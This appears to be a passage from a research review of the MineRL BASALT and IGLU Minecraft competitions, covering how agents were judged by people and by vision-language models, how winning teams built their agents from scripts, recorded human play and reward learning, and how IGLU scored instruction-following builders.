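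A good result on a single factor can also be misleading. Milani and colleagues recommend checking that the random agent scores badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. An agent that gets almost nothing done has little chance to damage a farm.

### What the rankings leave open

The ratings are relative to the group of agents being compared. If every team had improved by the same amount between 2021 and 2022, the normalised scores would not have changed, so comparing the two leaderboards does not measure progress. The human players and the random agent served as reference points in the second contest, and both humans finished far above every trained agent.

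An agent could win a comparison without completing the task. One judge preferred an agent in the waterfall task that had not finished, because it seemed able to find its way around, while its opponent could not climb the side of a mountain.

Small differences in rank may not be repeatable. In 2021 the top three teams were well ahead of the others but close to each other. Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging could plausibly have put those three in a different order.

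Contestants had even less reliable information while developing their agents. For 2021, the organisers planned a public leaderboard based on comparisons by volunteers and contestants. It received too few comparisons, and its order was completely different from the final one. Under AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules, the organisers instead graded one recording per task from 1 to 5, where 1 meant random behaviour, 2 the level of the baseline and 5 human level. These grades gave contestants a rough guide and did not count towards the final result.

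A deeper limitation for studying goal inference is that the judges did not set the goal. They were strangers deciding which video better fitted a paragraph somebody else had written. The organisers also told them on the form that its specific questions might help them decide, so their verdicts partly reflect what the organisers thought was worth asking. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues argued that this did not matter for a contest, because contestants should aim to satisfy the judges whatever the organisers cared about. They added that checking whether such judgments match what is valuable would be important in real applications. Someone who wanted a house for a particular purpose could be disappointed with the one the judges preferred, and BASALT cannot detect that.

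### Replacing the judges with models

Human judging is too slow and costly to repeat after every change to an agent. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues proposed using automated judges for quick feedback during development and people for the final comparisons. Researchers have since tried vision-language models, which take in both images and text, as judges.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues built a judge of this kind for Minecraft in *MCU* (2023). In the version they presented in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes criteria for a task, then looks at one frame in every 30 and scores the attempt on six qualities, including progress, efficiency and creativity. To test it, they asked 20 expert players to compare pairs of videos. GPT-4o's choices matched the players' with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 91.5 out of 100 across the six qualities. Broken down by type of task, the average was 84, ranging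 from 100 for exploration to 62 for crafting. On a sample of 30 videos, GPT-4o cost about an eighth as much as the human raters.

However, the comparison used only the 236 pairs for which a player had named a winner, and left out those marked as a tie or as "both are bad". More than a third of the 2022 BASALT verdicts were draws, so the test omitted the kind of case that BASALT's judges found hardest. When the model scored single videos, its correlation with human ratings was 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity. The correlation between people's own ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.83 and 0.69, so much of the disagreement about creativity would remain if a human replaced the model.

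Allowing ties lowers agreement between models and human judges. *BrowserArena* (2025) asked models to compare two web-browsing agents or declare a tie on 25 tasks. GPT-4o matched the human verdict 68% of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini 58%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it read only a written record of the agents' actions, and fell to 48% when it saw only the animated screen recordings. BASALT judges also see only a recording. Newer models may read video better, though the choice of model still matters. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people and several models rated progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Pairs of people came within one level of each other 93% of the time. The small model Qwen3.5-9B came within one level of a human rating 90% of the time, compared with 77% for the much larger Gemma-4-31B.

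A model can rank agents correctly without being reliable on individual pairs. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) tested AI systems that make videos by writing code. The averaged scores of its model judges ranked nine systems in almost the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.98), but matched people's verdicts on only 73% of individual pairs. Agreement was 63% on pairs with nearly equal scores, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Some errors consistently favoured or penalised particular systems, so collecting more verdicts would not remove them. The model judges also gave pairs that people had labelled "both bad" the same average score as other pairs. In a contest like BASALT, where many agents fail the task, such a judge might identify the best entry without detecting that it was bad.

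When a program can check part of a task, using it seems better than asking a model to watch video. *SWE-Game* (2026) compared the two methods on video games written by AI, using 1,200 features that people had marked as working or defective. Programs that tested the features directly reached 93% accuracy, averaged over the working and defective ones, while a model watching video reached 78%. The model was much better suited to judging appearance, where its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83. For BASALT's waterfall task, this suggests that a program could check the game's internal state to see whether the agent had placed any water, a model could compare the pictures, and people could judge the close cases.

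## What the BASALT agents learned from recorded human play

BASALT's judges saw only videos, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned what a good waterfall looks like or was following steps that its developers had written. The difference matters for goal inference because, in the winning entries of both years, the developers themselves did much of the work of turning each task's English description into behaviour.

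In 2021 the organisers gave teams 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task, and not all of the attempts succeeded. Before awarding prizes, they retrained the leading agents with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together.

### KAIROS and its hand-written plan

KAIROS, the team that won in 2021, first tried plain behaviour cloning, but had too few recordings for it to work well. Instead, the team divided each task into steps and wrote a state machine, a program that decides which step the agent should carry out at each moment (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*).

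The program used an image classifier to tell when to move on to its next step. To train the classifier, the team labelled 81,888 frames from the recordings according to which of 12 situations each one showed, such as being inside a cave, standing at the top of a mountain, or facing about six by six blocks of open ground. More than half of the labels were "none". The classifier took the agent's 64 by 64 pixel view as input.

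For the waterfall, the agent worked through four steps:

1. It walked until the classifier reported the top of a mountain.
2. It placed some extra blocks, to make the waterfall taller.
3. It looked down and poured out the water.
4. It walked forward, turned round and threw a snowball to take the picture.

The agent copied only walking from people, because the team removed every action except movement from the recordings before training a network on them. The developers supplied the rest of the goal, including the ideas that a beautiful waterfall is a tall one and that a good place to photograph it is a short walk away. One of the 12 situations was named "good waterfall view", but it only meant that water was visible.

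For the pen and the house, the agent looked for open ground and then repeated the actions a recorded player had taken while building. It therefore could not adapt its design to the surrounding village, although the point of the house task was to match that village.

To lure animals into the pen, the agent also had to find its way back to animals it had passed. The rules did not let it read its own position, so the program estimated it from the agent's actions. A Minecraft character walks at 4.317 metres per second, or about 0.216 metres per frame at 20 frames per second. When the agent got stuck behind an obstacle, the program kept adding distance, and its map became wrong.

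Goecks and colleagues measured how much the copied walking contributed by building a second version of the agent that explored at random but kept the classifier and the state machine. They asked seven people to make 268 comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, the TrueSkill ratings for doing the task best were 20.3 for behaviour cloning alone, 24.2 for the version that explored at random, 25.5 for the full agent and 32.6 for people. The uncertainty on each of the two middle ratings was about 1.4, so the copied walking may have added very little. In the house task, the version that explored at random was rated higher than the full agent, at 25.8 compared with 23.8.

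On the waterfall task, the evaluators preferred the full agent to the human recordings in 70% of direct comparisons. Goecks and colleagues explain that the agent always attempted all four steps, while the recorded players were not always able or willing to do the task as described.

### Obsidian and the reward hidden in the recordings

Obsidian, which came second, wrote much less of the goal by hand. The team used one method for all four tasks, with no image labels and no feedback beyond the recordings. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) had introduced this method as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

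Many earlier methods of this kind train a reward and a policy against each other, which tends to be unstable. IQ-Learn trains a single function, Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward the agent can still collect if it takes action a in situation s. The policy follows directly from Q:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / exp V(s), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over every action b the agent could take, and V(s) measures how good the situation is overall. Suppose an agent on a mountain can pour its water, with a Q of 2, or walk on, with a Q of 0. Since exp 2 is about 7.4 and exp 0 is 1, it pours with probability 7.4 / 8.4, or 88%, and V is log 8.4, or about 2.1.

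The reward also follows from Q:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The reward for an action is its Q minus the discounted value of the next situation. If pouring has a Q of 2, the situation after it has a value of 1.5, and γ is 0.99, the reward for pouring is 2 − 1.485, or about 0.5.

Training looks for the Q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

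E_people[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term is large when the reward is high for what people did in the recordings, and the function φ makes further increases in reward count for less and less. The second term subtracts the value of the starting situation s₀, which is roughly what the best possible behaviour could earn under the same reward. This prevents training from improving the score just by raising Q for every action, so it favours a reward under which the recorded people did nearly as well as possible.

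Behaviour cloning learns the right action for each screen separately. In IQ-Learn, the value of each situation depends on the situations that follow, so training accounts for where an action leads. Obsidian also trained on the agent's own play, which includes predicaments the recorded players never got into.

The team gave its network a memory, which helped with behaviour that depends on what the agent has just done. This let the agent learn to swim, which requires repeating one action for a long time. It also learned to stay near its waterfall and end the task there. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, this made a large difference to whether the agent succeeded.

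The developers selected the actions available to the agent in each task, adjusted training time to how hard the task seemed, and let the agent end an episode only when it was sufficiently confident. But they did not tell it to look for a mountain or build a tall waterfall, so whatever it learned about waterfalls came from the recordings.

It is hard to tell what the agents learned from the recordings. Garg and colleagues found that the rewards IQ-Learn inferred on standard test problems correlated strongly with the true ones, but BASALT has no true reward to compare with. Obsidian's agent may have learned that people like waterfalls in scenic places, or only that they usually pour water soon after climbing.

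### A reward model that was accurate but did not help

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, set out to train a reward model on preferences between short video clips and then use reinforcement learning to raise the agent's score. The team ran short of time to collect human judgments, so it generated the preferences with three rules:

- A clip of a person beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random behaviour.
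- A clip from late in an episode beats one from earlier, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

The reward model learned to predict these preferences with more than 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent. The team left the reward model out and submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

The rules explain why high accuracy meant so little. A network may be able to tell a person from a half-trained agent just by how smoothly the camera moves, which has nothing to do with caves or animal pens. The team similarly suspected that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. They expected real human feedback to work better. A person comparing two of the agent's waterfalls would have to decide which waterfall was better.

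Of the three leading teams, only KAIROS used human feedback beyond the recordings, in the form of image labels.

| 2021 entry | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

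KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average over the other three tasks was −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. A hand-written plan worked very well where a short list of steps was enough to impress the judges. KAIROS did only about as well as the baseline at finding caves, where the agent mostly had to navigate and recognise what it saw.

### What VPT added in 2022

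For the second contest, teams could start from VPT, a model that could already play Minecraft. Recordings for behaviour cloning must include the player's key presses and mouse movements, which ordinary online videos lack. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a network to fill in the missing actions.

Researchers first paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the video frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the result of the action is already on the screen. If a log breaks off a tree and drops, the player must have been holding down the attack button. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.

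Baker and colleagues then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained VPT on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. VPT learned to cut down trees, swim, hunt animals and turn logs into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cloning model has to infer a player's intent from past frames alone. If the player has just cut down several trees and opened the crafting screen, the model has to infer what they plan to make. So VPT learns something about goals, but only about what players in general tend to want. Its developers acknowledged that nobody could ask it to do a specific task. When they added the videos' spoken captions as an input in early experiments, they could steer it only weakly.

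The choice of videos also limited what VPT could learn about building. Baker and colleagues kept only survival-mode footage, which excluded the creative-mode sessions in which people build most freely. They later trained VPT further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. Afterwards it made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make stone tools. But they measured the items it collected and crafted, not the quality of any house.

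Teams had a new set of recordings to direct VPT towards the BASALT tasks. Milani and colleagues put it at over 600 hours in their report on the contest, but *BEDD*, also by Milani and colleagues, gives 361. The lower figure is better documented because *BEDD* breaks it down by task, with 85 to 97 hours for each. Twenty contractors, paid $20 an hour, made most of the recordings, with some help from the organisers.

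These recordings are an imperfect guide to the goal. Milani and colleagues count 95% of the attempts as successful, but this only means that the player ended the episode instead of dying or running out of time, and nobody checked whether each waterfall was beautiful. In 67 of the cave recordings, a player found a cave, kept exploring it, and then left to look for others. An agent that copied those recordings would learn to move on after finding a cave.

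### GoUp's detectors and scripts

GoUp, from the Chinese games company NetEase, won in 2022 with a design much like the one KAIROS used the year before. The team noticed that all four tasks follow the same steps: walk around, find the right place or thing, then do something there. The agent learned the first two steps and followed scripts for the third.

The team trained VPT further on the cave recordings and used it for walking. To find things, the team trained detectors on hand-labelled images, using 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. When the detector identified flat ground, a script moved the agent and checked the result by how the picture changed. The script could also dig or place blocks to level the ground, and it moved the agent elsewhere if nothing worked.

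GoUp's agent built its house using fixed sequences of actions, one each for parts such as pillars, walls and doors. It used the screen image to tell which stage the building had reached and to line itself up. The team designed the house, so the agent could build a recognisable one without having learned anything about what houses look like or why people want them to match.

A script suits house building because the job takes so many actions. In the recordings, people clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, around 180 times per house. If a cloned agent had a 99% chance of placing each block correctly and never repaired a mistake, it would finish only about 16% of its houses without an error.

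### UniTeam, voggite and the teams that asked people

UniTeam, which placed second, copied actions from the recordings instead of training a network for the tasks. Its agent used VPT to turn its recent frames, and every moment in the recordings of that task, into lists of numbers. It found the recorded moment whose list was closest to its own and copied what the player did next. At every step it checked whether its situation still resembled the recording, and it searched again when the difference passed a threshold or after 128 steps (about six seconds).

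A later paper from members of the team, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), describes the same two triggers for a new search. The developers set the agent's goal only by choosing which recordings it searches. With cave recordings the agent looks for caves, and with house recordings it does what people do while building houses. However, it has no representation of a finished house to compare with its own. It copies an action because the recorded scene looks like its current one, even if the recorded player was on their third wall and the agent hasn't started its first.

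The third-placed team, voggite, improved the cloning baseline. It gave more weight in training to rare but important actions, such as emptying the bucket, which may happen only once in a waterfall recording of about 1,700 frames. The team also wrote rules for how the agent's behavior should change after certain actions. For example, after pouring its water, the agent should start climbing down the mountain to take the picture, and after starting to build, it should walk forward less.

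Two other teams tried to learn what people prefer. KAIROS abandoned its state machine and combined three sources of information: VPT, IQ-Learn on the recordings, and a reward model trained on people's choices between videos of its own agent. If the reward model gives clip A a total of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R_A / (exp R_A + exp R_B)

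Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A reward 1 point higher corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The agent then tries to earn more of this reward while staying close to the recorded play. This is closer to goal learning than anything GoUp did, because people can correct the agent's own mistakes and the developers don't have to define a good waterfall. KABasalt had a similar plan, and put most of its effort into making VPT work with existing software for reward learning.

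Both teams finished below the cloning baseline. The table gives normalised scores for these teams, the baseline, the random agent and the two expert human players.

| 2022 entry | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human player 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
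| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

Milani and colleagues write that GoUp's total is 2.09, but its four scores add up to 2.91, which fits the average of 0.73.

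GoUp was far ahead on the waterfall and house tasks, where it relied most on scripts. On the cave task, UniTeam did better by copying moments from recorded human play than GoUp did with its detector. GoUp still finished closer to the cloning baseline than to the weaker of the two human players.

The low scores of KAIROS and KABasalt are poor evidence against learning from preferences. Both teams tried to combine large models with reinforcement learning, which is hard to get working, and each had a single graphics processor for at most four days. They also had little human feedback. If each comparison took five minutes, as it did for the final judges, ten hours would yield about 120 comparisons across all four tasks. Shorter clips would have allowed more comparisons, but a short clip can't show whether a house suits its village.

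### Whether the contest tested goal learning

The winning teams in both contests wrote large parts of their solutions by hand, so one could object that BASALT did not test goal learning. On this view, the developers inferred the goal from the task description and wrote it into the agents, which only carried it out.

According to the 2021 retrospective, the organisers made the final score depend on all four tasks partly to favour general methods over scripts for one task. But because there were only four tasks, all known in advance, a team could write a script for each one.

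In their report on the second contest, Milani and colleagues acknowledge the tension and defend the choice to allow any method. Earlier Minecraft contests had restricted methods, so the organisers had to check every entry and repeatedly explain what was allowed. For BASALT they instead offered separate research prizes. Each of five advisers read descriptions of the methods, watched videos and gave $1,000 to one team. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. The advisers generally preferred elegant and ambitious ideas, even when the scores were low.

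This answers part of the objection. A ban on scripts would have been hard to define, since almost every entry contained some hand-written choices, including small ones like Obsidian's rule for when to end an episode. Allowing scripts also gave learning methods a useful standard to beat. But a research prize is given for an interesting idea, and winning one is not evidence that the idea works. The prize money was also an incentive to use scripts, with $7,000 for first place. KAIROS won in 2021 with a hand-written plan, then came ninth in 2022 when it followed the spirit of the contest.

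A contest could avoid most of the problem by keeping its tasks secret until teams had submitted their training code. The code would then have to train an agent on recordings and human feedback for a task the teams had never seen, and a script for building houses would not help if that task were digging a moat.

### Learning the task from video alone

In October 2026, Ryu, Chen and colleagues returned to the BASALT tasks in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* with an agent that relies much less on its developers. Their method, Mirror, uses two networks. A video planner uses what has been on the screen to generate the next 1.6 seconds of video as they might look if a person were doing the task. An action model then predicts the key presses and mouse movements that would make the game follow that video.

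The action model does the same job as VPT's inverse dynamics model, but it trains without records of which keys people pressed. It learns by trying to follow the planner. Suppose the planned video shows water pouring from a bucket, and the action model, still early in training, makes the agent jump. The attempt fails, but it produces a correct example of what the jump key does. The training software also adds random variation to the actions, so the agent eventually presses the right button, the water pours out, and the action model learns from that. Meanwhile, the planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

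Only the planner needs task-specific training. Ryu and colleagues first trained it on nearly 3,000 hours of the contractors' Minecraft play, then trained a separate version for each BASALT task on recordings of people doing it. They gave these versions no description of the task. Players press Escape when they consider the job finished, but the video doesn't show this, so the researchers had the planner predict a grey screen at that point to learn when to stop.

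To keep the planner on task, they compare its predictions with those of a planner trained on less specific play and exaggerate the difference. This favours actions that people take more often when making a waterfall than when playing in general. The reasoning about the wall in the assistance game is similar, in that an action is informative if it is much more likely under one goal than another.

After five hours of practice in the game, Mirror found caves more reliably than any of the earlier agents. Ryu and colleagues tested it on the 2022 contest's 11 worlds for each task and took the earlier agents' attempts from the published recordings. KAIROS here means the team's 2022 entry.

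| Success rate | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, action model trained on human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Each agent's percentage corresponds to a whole number of worlds out of 11. Mirror found a cave in nine worlds and UniTeam in seven, so the gap between them could easily be luck. The gain from using recorded human actions is one world in each of the two tasks. The lead over KAIROS and cloning, which found a cave in three worlds, is harder to attribute to chance.

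Ryu and colleagues also ran four newer agents that work from the screen and take instructions or examples as input. JARVIS-VLA (2025) found a cave in 36% of worlds, while OpenHA (2025) and the older STEVE-1 and GROOT each found one in 45%. None of the four, which lacked recordings of the tasks themselves, completed any of the other tasks. Ryu and colleagues report that the agents had trouble following the task descriptions.

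Mirror's planner can also take short, simple instructions. In a separate test with ten requests, such as chopping down a tree or digging into the ground, the agent succeeded 64% of the time. It always chopped down the tree, but it placed blocks on request in only 30% of attempts, which suggests it may struggle with building.

Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to make the waterfall through learned behaviour alone. Obsidian's 2021 agent may have been first, since it learned from recordings to pour its water, stay nearby and end the task there. Ryu and colleagues did not include that agent in their comparison.

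No learned agent in the table built a pen or a house. One likely reason is the length of these tasks. People took about a minute and a half to make a waterfall, but six and a half minutes to build a house. Finding diamonds, a different challenge, can take up to an hour, and Ryu and colleagues had to add hand-written rules for choosing which of 16 subgoals the planner should pursue next. A similar list for houses might help, but developers would again be specifying part of the goal themselves.

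### What a success rate leaves out

These results use a different measure from the contests. In the cave task, an agent succeeds if it enters a cave or a ravine. In the waterfall task, it must pour out the water and end the episode with the waterfall in view. For Mirror, reaching the time limit counts as ending the episode. The measure doesn't require a beautiful waterfall or a scenic picture.

On the cave task, the rule ranks the agents in close to the human judges' order, because whether an agent has found a cave is mostly a matter of fact. It puts UniTeam first among the old entrants, then GoUp, then KAIROS tied with cloning.

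GoUp built a house in 10 of the 11 worlds, almost as often as people did. But the judges, who were asked about style, location and harm to the village, gave it 1.11, while the two human players scored 2.34 and 2.28. The rule for counting a house as a success therefore misses a difference of more than a point, which reflects most of what made the task hard to specify. Ryu and colleagues state their rules for the cave and the waterfall but not for the house, so it is unclear how much of the task description a successful house had to satisfy.

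A success rate also counts a near miss as a failure. UniTeam, KAIROS and cloning all score zero on the waterfall task, whether the agent never poured its water or poured it and then looked the wrong way.

Mirror and GoUp tie on the waterfall, at four worlds each, and human judges could have added the most here. Judges had already found GoUp's choice of place and its pictures poor. Mirror learned from people who were trying to make something attractive, so its waterfalls might well be better. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as varied and similar to those that people make, but they did not ask judges to compare them. The benchmark rules in Milani and colleagues' *BEDD* call for human judges in any final evaluation, and the dataset includes the old entrants' videos so that researchers can run this kind of comparison.

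## Building from a person's instructions in the IGLU competitions

In IGLU, one person knows exactly what the target structure looks like and describes it in a chat window. The agent has to work out the structure from that description and build it. BASALT's judges instead compared agents against a paragraph of English, because nobody had a particular waterfall or house in mind.

### Architect and builder

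IGLU took this arrangement from *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019), which describes a two-person building game. The architect sees the target structure and can walk around the builder's world, but cannot touch any blocks. The builder has 120 blocks in six colours and never sees the target. The architect watches the builder work, and the two type messages to each other until the builder's structure matches the target. The builder's structure can stand anywhere in the building zone and face in any of four directions.

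The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 games that 40 student volunteers played over about 62 hours in total. It includes the players' messages, screenshots and every block that the builders placed or removed. The games cover 150 target structures of 6 to 68 blocks, averaging 23.5. Builders placed or removed blocks an average of 49.5 times per game, more than twice the number of blocks in the average target.

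Some of the extra moves were necessary. A Minecraft block has to touch the ground or another block when a player places it, but it stays in the air if the player then removes its neighbour. More than half of the targets contain floating blocks. An architect might just ask for a floating yellow block, and the builder has to know to put a support under it first and remove the support afterwards.

The instructions also rely on what both players can see and remember. Architects wrote things like "two more in the same direction", and one described a target as "either a chicken or a gun turret". Another made up the name "r-windows" for a shape and used it for the rest of the game. *MDC-R* (2025), a version of the corpus that labels what such expressions refer to, notes that these references can change as the structure grows.

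The human pairs completed every structure, so their conversations were good enough for a builder who could ask questions and get corrections from the architect. A program working from a recording cannot ask questions, and the corrections it reads are for the human builder's mistakes. When the architect complains that two shapes overlap too much, the program may have made a different mistake, which nobody will point out.

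### 2021: a random builder with the right colours

Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU*, call an agent that cannot ask questions a "silent" builder. In both years of the contest, a silent builder had only the screen image, its inventory, a compass and the text of the conversation during testing. Developers could also use the block grid during training.

The 2021 agent ran in Minecraft itself. Contestants could control it as a human player would, move it in steps from the centre of one block to the next, or let it fly freely. The agent gained 2 points whenever its structure's overlap with the target grew and lost 2 whenever the overlap shrank. It lost 1 point for placing a block that didn't help and gained 1 for removing such a block.

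Each of the organisers' example agents could build only one target structure. Kiseleva and colleagues report that the agents using the block grid managed only the simplest structures, such as an L of five blocks. An agent using images learned to place about 12 blocks correctly in a structure of 18. The two kinds of agent used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that images are easier to learn from. The results also don't measure how well the agents understood instructions, because an agent that always builds the same structure can ignore them.

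The winning team, Hybrid Intelligence, trained a classifier to pick out the colours mentioned in the conversation. Its agent then acted at random, except that it usually chose blocks in those colours. It did not infer what shape the architect wanted. Its completion score was 0.365, where 1 is a perfect build.

NeuroAI came second with a score of 0.34, although its agent was much closer to what the contest was meant to encourage. A language model predicted the target's block grid from the conversation, a second network compressed the screen image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning combined the two. The 2021 rules scored each attempt at its best moment, which probably helped Hybrid Intelligence's random builder.

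Three judges also compared videos of the two agents carrying out the same instructions, without knowing which agent was which. They preferred the Hybrid Intelligence agent 88% of the time, but both agents were weak, and the preference doesn't show that the agent followed the instructions. In the separate architect track, where programs wrote the instructions, no team beat the organisers' baseline.

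### 2022: a faster simulator and a stricter score

The organisers blamed part of the poor 2021 results on how slowly Minecraft ran, and replaced it with IGLU Gridworld, a simplified copy written in Python. According to Kiseleva and colleagues, Gridworld was about 20 times faster with images, and 85 times faster without them, than the old environment. An agent could wait, step in four directions, jump, break a block, place a block or select one of six colours. It could also turn its view freely and decide when it had finished.

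Each task now started partway through a job. The simulator placed the blocks described earlier in the conversation, and the agent had to carry out the latest instruction. In much of the new data, a person had built for a minute and then written an instruction for repeating what they did, so the "target" was whatever that person had made.

The main score was F1, which combines the share of the blocks the agent placed that were correct with the share of the required blocks that it placed.

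precision = correct blocks / blocks the agent placed

recall = correct blocks / blocks in the target

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the target is a row of four red blocks with a yellow block on top of the left end. The agent places the yellow block and three of the red ones correctly, leaves out the fourth, and adds two blue blocks. Four of its six blocks are correct, so its precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Its recall is 4/5, or 0.8, and its F1 is 0.73. An agent that placed one correct block and stopped would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33.

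If the agent builds all five blocks correctly but one cell too far along the row, only three of the five, all red, overlap the target in a cell-by-cell comparison, so F1 is 0.6. If it builds them one cell in front of the row, nothing overlaps and F1 is 0, even though the shape is correct.

To avoid this, the reward in both years depended on the best overlap the program could find by shifting and turning the structure. Under that rule, both misplaced copies count as perfect matches. So does a copy with the yellow block on the right-hand end, because it matches after a half turn. An agent that confuses left and right therefore loses no reward in this example, though the architect in the original game would also have counted the turned copy as a match.

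Kiseleva and colleagues write in their retrospective that the final 2022 score counted only changes to the starting world. If 20 blocks are already standing and the instruction is to add two, scoring the whole structure would give an agent that does nothing an F1 of 0.95, because 20 of the 22 target blocks are in place. Counting only the two new blocks gives it 0. Tasks that required more changes also had more weight in the average.

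### From text to planned blocks to movement

The organisers' baseline for 2022, by Skrynnik and colleagues, handles the job in three stages.

T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, reads the architect's messages and writes building commands. If the architect asks for a stack of four yellow blocks, the model writes a command for a first yellow block and then commands for blocks one, two and three cells above it. Software converts these commands into a planned block grid. The researchers trained the model on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, adding copies of each example with the colours swapped. The model receives no description of the current world, so the researchers also gave it the last three instructions and its commands for them.

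The second stage is a set of hand-written rules that turns the plan into a list of single blocks to place or remove. It works from bottom to top and from left to right, so that the agent doesn't block its own way. For a floating block, the agent builds a tower up to the right height. It then builds a second tower to stand on, removes the supports under the floating block, and takes down the second tower.

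In the last stage, a network moves the agent and places each block. Its inputs are the screen image, the inventory, the compass and the position of the next block, and it was trained by reinforcement learning over a billion steps. A block in the right cell earned 1 point, a block one cell away 0.25 and a block two cells away 0.05, while blocks more than three cells away lost points. The agent got an extra half point for correctly placing a block under its feet, which helped it build upwards. It also had to learn to signal when it was ready for the next block.

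Only the language model infers what the person wants. The movement network was trained on random structures and does not receive the conversation.

To find out where the errors came from, Skrynnik and colleagues also scored a "perfect builder" that carried out the language model's plans without mistakes.

| F1 by type of structure | Floating | Partly built at the start | Tall | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
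| Full baseline | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Same plans, perfect builder | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.366 | 0.270 |

Errors in understanding language accounted for most of the lost score. Even with perfect movement, the plans scored only 0.270 out of 1. Clumsy building then lowered the score by another 0.066, or about a quarter. On tall structures, it lowered the score by more than half.

The training data may explain some of the bad plans. People in the original corpus gave directions from the builder's point of view, such as "to your left", because nothing in their world marked north or south. But the IGLU instructions, on which Skrynnik and colleagues tested the baseline, use compass directions. The language model also had to guess what was already built from its own earlier commands, which is especially hard with partly built structures.

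Movement was still a serious problem. Kiseleva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent received the target grid directly, along with its own position and the blocks already in place, so it had no text or images to interpret. It placed or removed a single block correctly almost 90% of the time but finished only 25% of whole structures. If errors are independent, a 90% success rate per block gives about a 25% chance of getting 13 blocks right in a row.

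Neither experiment isolates the effect of vision. The perfect builder doesn't need to see or move, so its advantage could come from skipping either one. The other agent received no images, so its failures don't measure how much harder the task is from pixels.

### The 2022 winners

The final test used different tasks from the ones in the baseline's own evaluation, and the baseline scored only 0.150.

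| 2022 entry | F1 | Precision | Recall | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 0.254 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 391 |
| FelipeB | 0.178 | 0.335 | 0.153 | 283 |
| Chuang | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.138 | 294 |
| Baseline | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.134 | 281 |

Happy Iglu won by replacing all three stages with one agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no separate plan or fixed building order. A ready-made language model converts the instruction into a list of numbers, and other networks process the image and store what the agent has seen. The team also supplied some hand-made features, such as the compass reading and a count of colours.

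The agent worked from pixels when tested, but its training also used the block grid. The part of the network that estimated future rewards took both the current grid and the target as input. The agent also had to reconstruct the current grid from its observations, which encouraged it to keep track of where the blocks were. The agent doesn't need the reward estimates or the reconstruction after training, so using the grid this way didn't break the rules.

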